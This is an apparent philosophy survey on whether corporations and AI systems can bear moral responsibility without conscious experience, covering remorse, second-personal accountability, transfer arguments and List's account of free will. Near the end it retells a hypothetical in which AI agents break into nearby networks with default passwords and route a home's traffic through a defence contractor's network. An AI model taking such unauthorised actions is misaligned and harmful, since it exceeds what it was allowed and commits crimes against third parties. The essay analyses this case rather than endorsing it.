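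LeBar (2019), in *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes*, thinks they have overlooked the victim. During the Second World War, the Japanese company Mitsubishi forced James Murphy, an American prisoner of war, to work in a copper mine. Prisoners there had only two hours of heat a day, and many died of pneumonia. In 2009 the Japanese ambassador offered a "heartfelt apology" to many people, including prisoners of war. Murphy and many other former prisoners turned their backs and left the room. In 2015 seven Mitsubishi executives met Murphy privately in Los Angeles, bowed to him and apologised for specific wrongs, such as depriving the prisoners of food and medical treatment. One spoke of "a pained sense of ethical responsibility". Murphy was satisfied and said he had not expected so much feeling.

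Whether remorse is felt may make no difference to Mitsubishi, which has no experiences, but it did matter to Murphy. LeBar draws on a later paper by Shoemaker, who defines remorse as a painful acknowledgement of what one did, seen from the victim's perspective. If Shoemaker is right, no policy can replace remorse. LeBar admits that Data, the android in *Star Trek*, makes a functional equivalent conceivable, but thinks we have no idea what it would be in a company. He prefers French's suggestion that a company's rules might turn an authorised employee's expression of feeling into the company's own attitude, as they turn directors' votes into the company's decisions. On this model, Mitsubishi adopted its executives' remorse.

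One of LeBar's explanations of why felt remorse matters is about its function. He borrows the economist Robert Frank's idea that emotions help people cooperate because they are reliable signs of commitment. A company could give other reliable signs, for example by binding itself to an expensive compensation scheme. But Murphy may have wanted more than that. If he had learned afterwards that the executives were actors who felt nothing, he would have had reason to feel cheated, even if Mitsubishi had kept every promise they made. So there is a fair case that full reconciliation requires somebody to feel remorse.

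However, this conclusion is only about making amends, and it leaves open who did wrong. Mitsubishi did not become responsible for the mine when its executives bowed. Shoemaker himself thinks companies can be blameworthy, although he considers angry blame out of place because they cannot feel remorse.

LeBar also doubts that a company could be indignant about wrongs done to others, as people are when they read about a brutal dictator. This doubt seems easier to answer, because a company could refuse to buy from suppliers who use forced labour, and tell them why, without being a victim itself.

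### Answering to other people

Perhaps accountability depends less on what an entity feels than on how it responds when someone makes a claim on it. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, develop this idea from the work of the philosopher Stephen Darwall. In their example, John is harassing Jane, and she tells him so. He might stop because he decides that harassment is undesirable in general. That would be good reasoning, but he would not have recognised that Jane herself is entitled to demand that he stop. To do that, he must treat her complaint as a new reason, one that exists because she made it. Darwall calls this ability second-personal competence, since it is exercised between an "I" and a "you". Morrison and colleagues give three conditions for a company to have it:

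- Attitude: other agents can form reactive attitudes towards the company.
- Address: people can start a dialogue with the company by expressing those attitudes to it.
- Authority: the company can recognise other people as sources of moral reasons, give weight to those reasons because of who they come from, and respond appropriately. An appropriate response is either a valid justification or an admission of fault, followed by amends.

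A hurricane fails the Address condition, even if people are angry with it. Companies are more promising. In 2017, David Dao was seriously injured when he was forcibly removed from a United Airlines flight. People complained to United, and they became angrier when it answered badly, at first trying to blame him. Morrison and colleagues do not claim that any company meets all three conditions. They think that a company needs a forum where people can address it, and that the forum must be connected to its decision-making. An email address for complaints that nobody in authority reads would not be enough.

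None of these conditions mentions feeling, but some philosophers think the Attitude condition requires it. Amy Sepinwall argues that we blame people to make them feel the discomfort of guilt, so blaming a company makes no sense. Morrison and colleagues accept that this would be a strong argument if the punitive element were part of the logic of blame rather than just one of its useful effects. Shoemaker argues that without felt remorse, a victim can never be sure that an apology is sincere. Morrison and colleagues reply that nobody can check what another human being feels, either. The most anyone can hope for is a credible signal, and Shoemaker concedes that a company might be able to give one.

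They also appeal to high-functioning autistic people, who in their view lack the standard emotional responses but still recognise other people's authority. This comparison is shaky. Semler cites research suggesting that autistic people readily share other people's feelings but have more difficulty representing what others are thinking. In any case, autistic people have experiences, so the comparison cannot show that an entity with no experiences could be accountable.

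The second-personal account usefully explains accountability by what happens between the parties, but it does not answer the argument from understanding. A complaints department can log Jane's complaint and send her a cheque without treating her as someone entitled to complain. If treating her as entitled to complain requires understanding what the harassment was like for her, an entity that has never felt anything may be unable to meet the Authority condition.

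### Borrowing feelings from the members

Kant's moral theory is a natural place to look for a moral agent without feelings, because Kant held that morality binds us as rational beings, whatever we happen to want. Hess (2018), in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?*, considers three increasingly demanding standards of Kantian moral agency and argues that companies can meet them all without phenomenal consciousness. Acme's way of working suggests how:

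1. The agent acts on principles that everyone could act on, and treats humanity as an end in itself. Acme could adopt a policy of never deceiving its customers and train its staff to follow it.
2. The agent also gives itself these principles, treats its own "humanity" as an end, and acts out of respect for the moral law. Here "humanity" has to mean something like the capacity for rational choice. Acme's board could arrive at the policy by reasoning from Acme's own commitments, protect Acme's ability to reason in this way, and keep to the policy because it is right, even when deception would pay.
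3. The agent draws, as far as necessary, on information and insights that come from empathy. Acme could employ people who can tell how its customers will feel, and give them a say in its decisions.

A company can plausibly follow principles and adopt them through its own deliberation, since both are functions. It is less clear whether a company can have respect for the moral law, because Kant described respect as a feeling, although one that reason produces. To meet this third standard, the company relies on people who do feel.

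Schwenkenbecher (2024), in *Are Corporations Like Psychopaths?*, defends companies in much the same way. Some philosophers think psychopaths are blind to moral reasons because they lack sympathy and guilt, and companies might seem blind for the same reason. Schwenkenbecher replies that a company's members can notice moral reasons on its behalf. In 2015, staff at the University of Western Australia were so angry about a proposed research centre that the university withdrew its offer to the centre's intended head, and she suggests that their anger helped the university make a better decision. She concedes that this defence fails for a group made up of psychopaths.

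Her main example shows that having members who can feel is not enough either. In May 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto blew up two rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia. People had used the shelters continuously for 46,000 years, and the gorge is sacred to its traditional owners, the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people. A survey that Rio Tinto commissioned in 2014 established how important the shelters were, but the company already had legal permission to damage them and did not reconsider. According to the company, its heritage unit knew of their importance but its senior executives did not. When the traditional owners asked for a delay, the heritage unit asked for the loading of explosives to stop, but workers then loaded more.

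People inside Rio Tinto understood what was at stake, and some of them presumably felt it. But the company lacked a reliable way for their knowledge to affect its decisions. Schwenkenbecher argues that this functional failure does not excuse Rio Tinto, because companies are responsible for how they handle information.

A defender of the consciousness requirement could accept all of this and insist only that some part of the system have experiences. This weaker requirement would exclude unfeeling machines but not companies. Semler recognises this possibility, and argues that something could be a moral agent without containing any consciousness.

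### A robot with everything except experience

Semler imagines philosophers and computer scientists building a robot that is meant to be a moral agent. They can give it any sophisticated capacity except consciousness. She identifies four capacities that moral agency requires and argues that the robot could have all of them.

Something that feels nothing could still act. On the standard theory, to act intentionally is to do something because of one's beliefs, desires and intentions. In Semler's example, Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but this belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea may, without feeling any longing, want a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. To intend something is largely to have a plan.

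A robot that feels nothing could have moral concepts. Semler thinks that having a concept means being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways. You can know what sandpaper is without having touched it. Pain is more difficult, because part of what we know about pain is how it feels. But the robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, how pain changes their behaviour, and that causing pain is bad. Raffaele Rodogno objects that we understand wrongness through moral emotions, much as we understand red by seeing it. He imagines a blind person who can identify colours with a device that detects the frequency of light, but cannot grasp why some colours are calming. Semler answers that this person still has the concept of red, even if part of it is missing, and that nobody has the whole of any concept.

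Something that feels nothing could respond to moral reasons. This involves noticing what is morally relevant, counting it for or against an option, and changing one's decision accordingly. Suppose Aleks can take a quick path home and injure a bystander on the way, or take a slow path and hurt nobody. He has to notice the threat of injury, treat it as a reason against the quick path, and take the slow one. People often notice such things through their feelings, but they also learn about them from descriptions, and so could a robot.

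Finally, something that feels nothing could understand morality, which takes more than following rules. On Alison Hills's account of understanding, which Semler uses, if you understand why an act is wrong, you can follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong and give your own. You can also conclude from the reasons that the act is wrong, identify the reasons when told that it is wrong, and do both in similar new cases. These are abilities to reason, and none of them obviously requires conscious experience.

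Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are "moral zombies", which lack autonomy and cannot respond to moral reasons because they are not sentient. Semler quotes her as saying that a moral agent must "feel the pull" of moral reasons. In her view, when we think about doing something, we imagine the pleasure or pain it might cause, and this motivates us. She thinks we need some sense of what pleasure and pain are, though we need not have felt every kind of pain.

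As an argument from caring, this shows only that something has to move the agent. A robot could strongly desire that other people be well off, and Semler suggests that it might even be less selfish than we are, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying desires about itself. People, too, sometimes do the right thing without feeling inclined to, or even when they feel inclined not to. Björnsson and Hess similarly hold that an agent cares if it notices what matters about others, responds for non-strategic reasons, and re-examines its priorities when it has failed to respond.

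Véliz's choice of zombies creates another difficulty for her. A zombie matches us in every function, so if feelings help people notice a wrong or act on it, something in the zombie gives it the same help. A list of useful things that feelings do therefore cannot establish the consciousness requirement. Such a list could support the more modest claim that nobody will in practice manage to build a machine that does these things without feelings. That claim is empirical, and the mere conceivability of zombies does not refute it.

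The argument from understanding is harder to answer. Semler points out that we can understand the moral importance of being a refugee without having been one. We also know that it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although we cannot imagine what its pain is like. But as she acknowledges, everyone in these examples has felt something bad. We think the octopus's pain matters because we take it to be unpleasant, and we know from our own case what unpleasantness is. The examples show that we can understand the moral importance of experiences we have not had, but not that we could do so if we had never felt anything.

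If pain is bad because of how it feels, the robot could still tell you this, and could estimate how bad a pain was from how hard people tried to avoid it. But it would know what makes pain bad only by description, and this would be a real gap in its understanding. Véliz's argument for the consciousness requirement also needs the premise that an agent with this gap cannot be responsible for causing pain. Semler sees no reason to accept that premise. She imagines a zombie that has hurt someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers compensation, and she doubts that its inability to feel the victim's pain should excuse it. The gap would matter even less for wrongs such as rigging a tender, which have little to do with how pain feels. Still, Semler concedes that her conclusion is partly speculative, because no known entity has moral understanding without consciousness. She claims only to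 have shifted the burden of proof to her opponents.

### Are companies zombies?

There is also the option of running Björnsson and Hess's argument backwards and denying that companies have beliefs at all. Leffler takes it in *Zombies Incorporated*. His targets are philosophers who put companies on a par with "standard agents", by which he means entities with the same type of psychology and mental states as human beings. He argues:

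1. If someone is a standard agent, we owe them an important kind of moral concern.
2. We do not owe companies that kind of concern.
3. Therefore, companies are not standard agents.

Leffler defends the second premise with common moral judgments. One is that companies should not have the vote. Another is that we may shut down a coal company that pollutes too much and spreads misinformation about the climate, but we may not kill a motorist who does the same amount of damage. He also imagines a president settling a dispute between workers who want a 5% rise and employers who want to invest the money instead. Either outcome would satisfy desires equally and make no other difference in the long run. Leffler thinks it obvious that the workers' desires matter more. He considers these judgments more certain than any theory of corporate agency that conflicts with them.

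The argument is valid, but not all of its premises support the idea that experience is what matters. Leffler would deny companies the vote because it would make them too powerful, which would be true even if they had feelings. The wage dispute is better evidence, because the two sides' desires are equally strong and the most obvious difference is that only the workers will feel anything. But this is evidence about whose welfare counts, and List and Pettit can agree with all of it, since they already hold that companies are moral agents without being moral patients. To show that companies cannot be responsible, one would have to add that only standard agents can be, which Leffler does not do. He writes that his arguments leave corporate moral agency "mostly untouched", and allows that a company with the right functional equivalents might deserve praise and blame, although many real companies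 may lack them.

Leffler's explanation of why companies fall short is more of a threat to corporate responsibility. He argues that a mental state must be one that its owner could experience. Kaitlyn's belief about Switzerland qualifies even while she is thinking about something else, because it could come to mind. A company could not experience any of its states, so he concludes that companies have no mental states and merely mimic agents that do. If he is right, Rönnegard has the support he needs for his claim that companies cannot form intentions.

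The possibility of zombies does not show that a being without experience has no beliefs. List accepts that zombies are possible and still ascribes beliefs to groups. For the rest of his case, Leffler relies on other philosophers' arguments that a being must be able to experience its mental states. Even if those arguments succeed, Björnsson and Hess can give up the word "belief", because they claim only that companies have whatever aspects of belief rational agency requires. Suppose an unfelt state of Acme's leads it to gather evidence about the river, count the harm as a reason to stop, and stop. Anyone who denies that Acme can be responsible then has to explain what a felt belief would add. Leffler's remarks on moral agency suggest that he does not think it would have to add anything.

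## Does the case for corporations carry over to AI systems?

If Acme can be responsible without feeling anything, perhaps a machine can be too. The reasoning behind this thought, which we can call the transfer argument, runs as follows:

1. An entity is fit to be held responsible if it meets certain functional conditions, such as List's conditions of moral agency, knowledge and control.
2. Some companies meet these conditions without having experiences.
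3. Nothing about electronic hardware prevents an AI system from meeting them too.
4. Therefore, an AI system could be fit to be held responsible without having experiences.

The conclusion is about what is possible, so it could be true even if no existing system qualifies. It follows from premises 1 and 3 alone, and companies serve as evidence for those premises. Someone might doubt premise 1 because they think responsibility requires experience, or premise 3 because they think it requires a human being. A responsible company looks like a counterexample to both views. But every company includes human beings who have experiences, so we need to ask how good a counterexample it is.

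### From company law to robots

An early version of the argument comes from law. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligence* (1992), the legal scholar Lawrence Solum pointed out that the problem of punishing a machine is not unique to AI, because corporations are subject to criminal liability although they are not human. Gabriel Hallevy argued in 2013 that once the law had accepted that abstract entities such as companies can be criminals, it would be unreasonable to exclude AI systems, because they simulate human attributes much better than companies do. Bhargava and Velasquez, who quote both writers, reply that we can learn little about moral responsibility from legal precedent, because the law has in the past held pigs, rats and snails criminally responsible.

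Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, made the comparison philosophical. She mainly aims to show that artificial agents could have rights like those of companies, but she treats responsibility as one of the qualifications. She therefore asks whether a machine could meet the conditions that List and Pettit set for groups. Her example is a military robot that comes across a child soldier preparing to shoot at civilians. Whatever the robot does, including nothing, will matter morally, so it faces the kind of choice the conditions require.

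The robot must also be able to judge that choice. Laukyte admits that she cannot use List and Pettit's argument here, because they hold that a group makes normative judgments through its members, and a robot has no members. Instead, she suggests that the robot might learn by observing people who behave well, and that if it acts as a good practical reasoner would, we can interpret it as reasoning, whatever goes on inside it.

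Neither substitute is quite enough. A robot might hold its fire because the soldiers it observed usually held theirs, without having judged that shooting a child is wrong. Laukyte concedes that a robot may not understand what is right about the behaviour it copies. List thinks that being interpretable as an agent is good evidence of being one, but that agency takes more than that. Laukyte is more convincing on premise 3, that nothing in a machine's programming rules out real normative reasoning in the future.

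List gives the fullest version of the argument. He observes that companies and AI systems both have to combine information from different sources, stay rational as a whole, and revise their beliefs as circumstances change. He suggests that group agents are a special case of AI, with people as the hardware instead of electronics. This idea builds on Rohit Parikh, who coined the term "social software" for procedures, such as voting systems, that resemble computations carried out by people. If companies are AI systems, corporate responsibility is already an example of AI responsibility.

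Not much depends on this last step, because even if we count companies as AI, we still have to ask whether AI that runs on people differs in some important way from AI that runs on chips. But even critics of AI responsibility agree that companies are a useful comparison. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, prefer it to the more common comparison with animals. Groups resemble us in having the rationality that philosophers usually associate with moral agency, which animals lack even though they share our sentience.

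List defends premise 3 mainly on the grounds that there is no known obstacle to it. Companies have compliance departments and ethics committees, and engineers could try to give a machine something that serves the same function. They could program moral constraints into it or train it on examples, such as thousands of traffic situations paired with the right response to each. Programmed constraints are easier to check than the results of training, especially in advance, but moral norms are very hard to write down precisely, and training may come closer to human judgment. List did not claim in 2021 that any existing system was a moral agent. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) takes a similar approach to free will, recommending that we ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to see a system as an intentional agent with the relevant capacities, instead of looking for some mysterious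 property.

### Made of people or made by people

Most philosophers find it harder to accept that machines can be responsible than that companies can. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, classifies the moral agency of companies as "contested" and that of AI systems as "controversial", and thinks it unlikely that any AI technology meets the standard for moral agency. If the transfer argument is sound, this difference in treatment needs a justification, and the obvious candidate is that companies consist of people.

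A company is made up of people, as an orchestra is made up of musicians. If all the musicians stop playing, the orchestra has stopped playing. An AI system is like a watch, which keeps ticking after the watchmaker leaves. Engineers build the system and owners put it to work, but none of them are part of it. In philosophers' terms, the musicians constitute the orchestra, while the watchmaker only causes the watch to exist.

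This difference affects the argument that an AI system is an agent distinct from the people around it. List and Pettit could support the corresponding claim about groups with their impossibility theorem. List concedes that he has no such theorem for AI, but he denies that he needs one. A group's attitudes supervene on (are fixed by) those of its members, so one might suspect that the group's attitudes merely summarise the members' attitudes. The theorem helps to answer that suspicion. An AI system's attitudes do not supervene on those of any human beings, so the suspicion does not arise.

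The reply is correct but limited. Suppose two copies of a trading program receive different market data, and one decides to buy while the other decides to sell. The beliefs and wishes of everyone at the firm that built them may be the same in both cases, so the programs' decisions cannot be a summary of what those people think.

But even a thermostat has this kind of independence. Its setting does not supervene on its owner's attitudes, since the owner may have forgotten what it is. List's reply shows that if an AI system makes moral judgments, they are not simply somebody else's, but it does not show that the system makes any. Whether there are any judgments at all is a less pressing question for the court that finds a defendant liable against the opinion of every judge. People can dispute whether the verdict is really the court's own, but the judges who voted on the premises certainly made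 judgments, whereas we cannot assume that a machine makes any.

The difference also affects who controls the machine. Laukyte argues that designers do not deprive a machine of control over its actions, just as our neurons do not deprive us of control over ours. The comparison suits a company's members, who are parts of it as neurons are parts of us, but designers are not parts of what they design. List's comparison with parents is better. Parents help make their children who they are, yet we do not normally hold them responsible for what their adult children do. He adds that some AI systems might evolve in an artificial environment and have no designer.

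The comparison with parents has its own weakness. One reason we stop blaming parents is that their children have become moral agents who can answer for themselves, and the question here is whether a machine can do that. List still holds that people who knowingly operate an AI system, authorise its use or design it may bear responsibility for what it does, to a degree that varies from case to case.

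### The reformed programmer

Bhargava and Velasquez think the difference between members and makers is so important that theories of corporate responsibility cannot help us understand AI. They borrow an example from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI system that approves mortgages repeatedly produces racist patterns. In Bhargava and Velasquez's version, a racist programmer wrote the system. He later gives up his racist beliefs, but the system goes on making the same decisions. They contrast this with their example of a racist organisation, which would start to change as soon as its members reformed.

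The example exaggerates the contrast by comparing the system's maker with the organisation's current members. The programmer is more like a bank's founder who wrote its lending rules and then retired. If the founder later renounced racism, the bank's decisions would not change either. The programmer could try to persuade the system's owner to retrain it or switch it off, much as the founder could write to the board.

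A company still differs from an AI system in that it relies on people to apply its standards, and those people can object to them. Besides its founder, the bank has loan officers who apply the rules every day. An officer who came to find the rules shameful could refuse to apply them before anyone had rewritten them. No such person is involved in the AI system's decisions, unless its owner has arranged for somebody to review each application.

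Bhargava and Velasquez argue from this that corporate responsibility faces a problem that AI responsibility avoids, because a company depends on its members to act, while an AI system acts by itself. Anyone who wants to defend AI responsibility would therefore do better to argue for it directly than to rely on a theory about companies that has more problems. If that theory is wrong, it cannot support AI responsibility, and even if it is right, it explains how an agent can act through other agents, which an AI system does not need to do.

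The case for AI doesn't depend on the case for companies, since premises 1 and 3 can stand alone. Semler's robot, for example, has no corporate parts. But the comparison is still useful because, whichever theory of corporate agency is right, anyone who blames BP but not a self-driving car needs a reason other than the car's lack of feeling. The theory of corporate agency also has fewer problems than Bhargava and Velasquez suppose if, as List and Pettit argue, a company and its members can control the same act at different levels.

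### Do companies borrow their moral sense?

Someone who blames BP but not the car could say that BP has people in it. Pettit calls an agent conversable if others can address it with reasons, and it can answer with reasons and change its conduct accordingly. List thinks well-organised companies are conversable, and that an AI system would also have to be conversable to count as a full moral agent. But a referee of his paper suggested that a company might respond to moral reasons only because, and only as far as, its members do.

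This becomes a serious objection to the transfer argument if a corporation's members respond to moral reasons because they are sentient. The University of Western Australia reconsidered a research centre partly because its staff were angry, though the university itself felt no anger. Perhaps every responsible company depends on sentient members for its moral sense in this way. If so, a machine would lack this source of moral sense because it has no members.

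According to *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage 2023), the philosopher Stephanie Collins defends a version of this view. She thinks that responsibility requires moral self-awareness, a felt attitude to the thought "I will do wrong". Companies can meet this requirement if they have members in whom this awareness can occur, but machines cannot. Courtenage replies that consciousness cannot be necessary for responsibility, because people blame and boycott companies that they know to be unconscious. This is a fair reply to those who think that a responsible agent must itself be conscious, but it doesn't refute Collins's view, because every company that people boycott has conscious members.

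List replies to the referee that conversability is multiply realisable, meaning that different mechanisms can produce it. The company as a whole must respond to reasons, but it doesn't matter how its organisation brings this about. An AI system would simply need a different mechanism.

List's reply leaves a gap, because an ability that several mechanisms can produce may still be beyond others. A bridge can be built from stone, steel or rope, but not from dry sand. To show that electronics can produce conversability, we need either a conversable machine or an explanation of conversability in which feeling plays no essential part. Companies can't provide the first, since they, like individual people, include sentient human beings. Today's chatbots are more relevant evidence, because they can discuss the reasons for and against an act and often change their answer when someone objects. But anyone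 who agrees with Véliz that a moral agent must feel the pull of reasons will say that a chatbot merely produces the right words. List's reply cannot persuade such a critic, because it assumes that conversability is a matter of function.

The critic must also show that a company's capacity for responsibility depends on its members' feelings, rather than on the language, memory, knowledge and ability to reason that they also bring to it. According to Rio Tinto, the problem at Juukan Gorge was that senior executives did not know how important the rock shelters were. A clear written report might have been enough to stop the blasting, whatever its author felt. A court can also reach a verdict that none of its judges accepts, so there may be no judge whose feelings match the verdict. The critic can reply, though, that the judges' moral sense shaped their votes on the premises.

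If members' feelings matter because of the information they provide, a machine could get that information elsewhere. It could ask people how a decision would affect them, or learn from what they have written. Someone who accepts companies but not machines as responsible agents would then have to insist that the feelings occur inside the agent. This looks arbitrary at first, because an employee's anger does not become the company's when she joins, so even on this view the agent we blame feels nothing.

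But a corporation's members do more than supply information. A loan officer appalled by the bank's rules can refuse to follow them, whereas people who answer a machine's questions can't make it act on their answers. Perhaps a responsible agent needs sentient people with power over what it does. This is the most plausible form of the objection, though it is unclear whether the officer's feelings are essential or whether it would be enough for her to judge the rules wrong and act on that judgment. We might find out by imagining a company that replaces its staff one at a time with unfeeling systems that do the same work equally well, and asking when, if ever, it stops being responsible.

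A recent dispute about free will raises much the same issue. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, treats his criteria as necessary but insufficient. It argues that strong free will requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, which requires phenomenal consciousness and the emotions that Strawson described. Companies are a possible counterexample, because a company founded purely for profit can adopt a new purpose and keep to it even when that is expensive. But the people who vote for the new purpose are conscious, so the example again shows only that the company itself need not be conscious.

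Companies are therefore good evidence that a responsible agent need not have experiences itself, but they are no evidence that an agent can be responsible when none of its parts have experiences either. To show that, defenders of AI responsibility need arguments about machines, such as Semler's argument that a robot could understand and respond to moral reasons without feeling anything.

### Rejecting both kinds of responsibility

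Mäkelä, who objected that companies are under their members' control, also rejects premise 2 and the conclusion. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), he and Raul Hakli argue that robots cannot be morally responsible because products of engineering lack the necessary autonomy. As List notes, they also argue against the moral responsibility of collective agents.

Hakli and Mäkelä set out both halves of this position in their earlier paper, where they argue that a group's independence is an illusion. Members create a group for their own purpose and choose a decision procedure to serve it. If the procedure sometimes gives the group attitudes that differ from theirs, that is what they wanted when they designed it. The discursive dilemma would then be a sign of the members' control. This argument is persuasive for a committee that has just written its own rules, but less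 so for an old company where most staff work under procedures they neither designed nor would have chosen.

Hakli and Mäkelä admit that this argument "does not fully carry over" to robots, because a group always remains under its members' control while a robot can eventually act without continuous human control. They don't conclude from this that robots are autonomous in the sense that matters for responsibility. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can perceive its surroundings, learn, and act without an operator. Philosophers usually mean self-government, which includes the ability to reflect critically on one's desires and endorse or change them. Laukyte uses the engineers' sense when she describes a machine's autonomy as something its makers confer and that grows as it learns. Hakli and Mäkelä need a separate argument against holding robots responsible, so they compare engineering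 a robot's values to brainwashing a person. They grant for the sake of argument that engineers might one day build robots with consciousness and emotions, so their objection would apply even to a machine that could feel guilty.

Some philosophers have suggested, as a compromise, that people and machines together form a hybrid agent in which the machine carries part of the responsibility. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* rejects this too, on the grounds that something that cannot be a moral agent cannot be partly responsible either. If that is right, a machine in a hybrid agent needs the same capacities to bear a small share of the blame as to bear all of it.

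Courtenage also compares design to manipulation. He thinks a company's founders shape its values much as programmers shape a machine's, but the company can overcome this influence because its decisions depend on human members who choose freely. Hakli and Mäkelä, by contrast, think these members deprive the company of its autonomy. Courtenage's view is more convincing if directors who follow the company's procedures are parts of the company rather than outsiders like the evil neuroscientist. But then a company has a defence against the charge of manipulation that a machine lacks.

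### Which arguments survive the move?

List's argument that some groups really are agents carries over to AI with little change. We can predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, while hardly anyone could do so by following the electrical signals. Instead of treating companies as agents, Spiegel wants to explain them through individuals who coordinate their intentions. The alternative for a machine is a mechanical account of how it works. That account may be enough for simple devices such as a robotic floor cleaner, and List allows that some of these are better seen as tools. The argument shows at most that a system is an intentional agent, and moral agency requires much more.

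An objection to the case for corporations also applies to AI systems. As Fourie explains, Velasquez holds that only conscious minds literally have beliefs and intentions, and that we can at most treat a company as if it had them. If Velasquez is right, an unfeeling machine has no intentions either.

Björnsson and Hess's strategy carries over to AI systems only in part. If responsibility requires only the function of guilt, that is as true of machines as of companies. But they also have to show that the entity can have a state with that function. Acme comes to have one by training, promoting and penalising its staff until they pay attention to the river. An engineer would need to find some other way to make a machine keep attending to a past wrong and put it right at some loss to itself.

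The arguments that fail for machines are those that depend on a company's members. A machine has no employees to notice moral reasons for it, as companies do in Schwenkenbecher's account, or to supply the empathy that Hess's most demanding Kantian standard requires. It also has no executives whose remorse it could adopt, as LeBar suggests Mitsubishi did. Pettit's practical argument for blaming companies fails too, because he thinks that finding a company responsible encourages its shareholders to put checks on its managers, and Bhargava and Velasquez point out that a machine has nobody inside it to encourage. Public criticism may lead the manufacturer to change the design, but people also criticise faulty toasters without holding them responsible. The lack of members also removes some objections, such as Velasquez's fear that people might sacrifice a company's members for the sake of the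 whole.

Arguments about whose act it was are easier to answer for AI systems than for corporations. French needed a rule for redescribing the executives' votes as an act of Gulf Oil, and critics doubted that such a rule could create an agent. When a robot's own program moves its arm, no one else's act has to be redescribed as the robot's. Velasquez originally objected that a company has no body under its direct control, but many robots have one. Mäkelä's worry about a corporation's members doesn't apply to a robot, although a similar worry arises about its designers.

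The difficulties for companies and AI systems are therefore almost opposite. The people in a company can tell right from wrong, and the dispute is about whether their judgments and acts ever count as the company's own. An AI system's acts are more clearly its own when nobody is directing it, but the harder question is whether it makes any moral judgments.

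## Do AI systems have the rationality and control that responsibility requires?

To be responsible, a machine would need control over what it does as well as moral judgment. Many people think a computer program cannot have this control because it only carries out its instructions. In his paper on free will, List replies that human cells also follow the laws of nature, so if being made of mindless parts ruled out control, humans would not have it either.

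List starts from ordinary practice. A judge who separates a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker does not ask whether the criminal could break the laws of physics. List thinks that free will, in the sense the judge needs, has three conditions:

- Intentional agency: the entity pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: more than one course of action is open to it.
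- Causal control: its intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

### Can a deterministic program choose?

Critics of the first condition say that a language model merely produces likely text and may give different users inconsistent answers. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), who point out that accurate beliefs would help a system predict text, so training for prediction could produce them. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) found individual units inside language models that track where places are and when events happened. This is evidence that models represent the world, but it does little to show whether they have goals.

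Alternative possibilities are harder to find in a deterministic program, since the exact state of its circuits fixes what it does next. List answers that "possible" means different things at different levels of description. Many circuit states can amount to the same beliefs and goals. Suppose one state leads to a left turn and another to a right turn, but both amount to believing that the two roads are equally quick and wanting to arrive early. Both turns are then possible given the program's beliefs and goals, even though its exact circuit state allows only one.

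This can look like ignorance rather than choice, because the coarser description leaves out the details that determine what the system does. List replies that we should use whichever level best explains the behaviour, and that explaining behaviour by goals always assumes the agent had options. An economist who explains why someone bought a bicycle assumes that they could have spent the money on something else. This reply is unlikely to satisfy people who think determinism rules out free will, but their objection applies equally to a deterministic human brain, so it gives them no reason to treat machines differently.

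For causal control, List requires that the agent would not have performed the act without a particular intentional state, and that with that state it would also have performed the act in similar circumstances. For example, a self-driving car might brake because it represents a pedestrian ahead. The car would have driven on without that representation, and it would still have braked with that representation in slightly dimmer light. The exact pattern of current in the car's chips does not meet the first condition, because the car would also have braked with a slightly different pattern.

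List ascribes free will to a system only where treating it as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. He excludes even a chess computer, because a rule that assigns a next move to every position describes it equally well. This boundary is awkward because if researchers found a workable mechanical explanation of a language model, we would lose our reason for ascribing free will to it, although the model would not have changed. List can say that explanations are only evidence of a system's capacities, but then he needs to explain what else those capacities consist in.

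List would not call a machine responsible just because it met all three conditions. He thinks great apes plausibly have free will in this sense, but they largely lack the capacity for moral thought. A machine that met the conditions would therefore have something close to the control that responsibility requires, but its moral agency and knowledge would have to be established separately.

### Responding to reasons

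John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave a different account of control in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They agree with Frankfurt that responsibility does not require alternatives. In their view, the process that actually produced the act must be the agent's own and must respond to reasons. A process responds to reasons if an agent acting from it would recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in an understandable pattern, and would act on a sufficient reason to do something else in at least one possible situation. Someone whose compulsion would override every reason fails this test.

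*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026) contains a story that shows how the two accounts apply. A homeowner lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. AI agents probe nearby access points, enter default passwords, and route the home's traffic through a defence contractor's network, which is a crime. Suppose for now that a single agent did all this.

On List's account, we would ask whether the agent represented the available networks and aimed at a faster connection. Changing the channel or recommending a new router would count as alternatives to using the contractor's network. The agent would have causal control if it used that network because it had adopted a plan to do so, would not have used it without that plan, and would have carried out the plan even if the router had been a different make.

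On Fischer and Ravizza's account, we would vary the agent's reasons and see whether it acted differently. Would it have stayed off the network if the name had been "Private, do not connect"? Would it have stopped if the network's owner had objected, or only if the homeowner had faced a fine? An agent that pursued speed and ignored every objection could meet List's conditions but would fail this test. With software, we can often check this by restoring the agent's starting state, changing a single reason, and running it again, whereas we can only guess what a human being would have done.

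Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, proposed a test of this kind for language models. Porter set the models' randomness to zero and predicted that they would adjust their moral judgments when a dilemma involved personal relationships or social pressure. But a person who changes a moral judgment because of pressure from friends may be responding badly to reasons. A good test must also check whether judgments stay the same when nothing morally relevant has changed.

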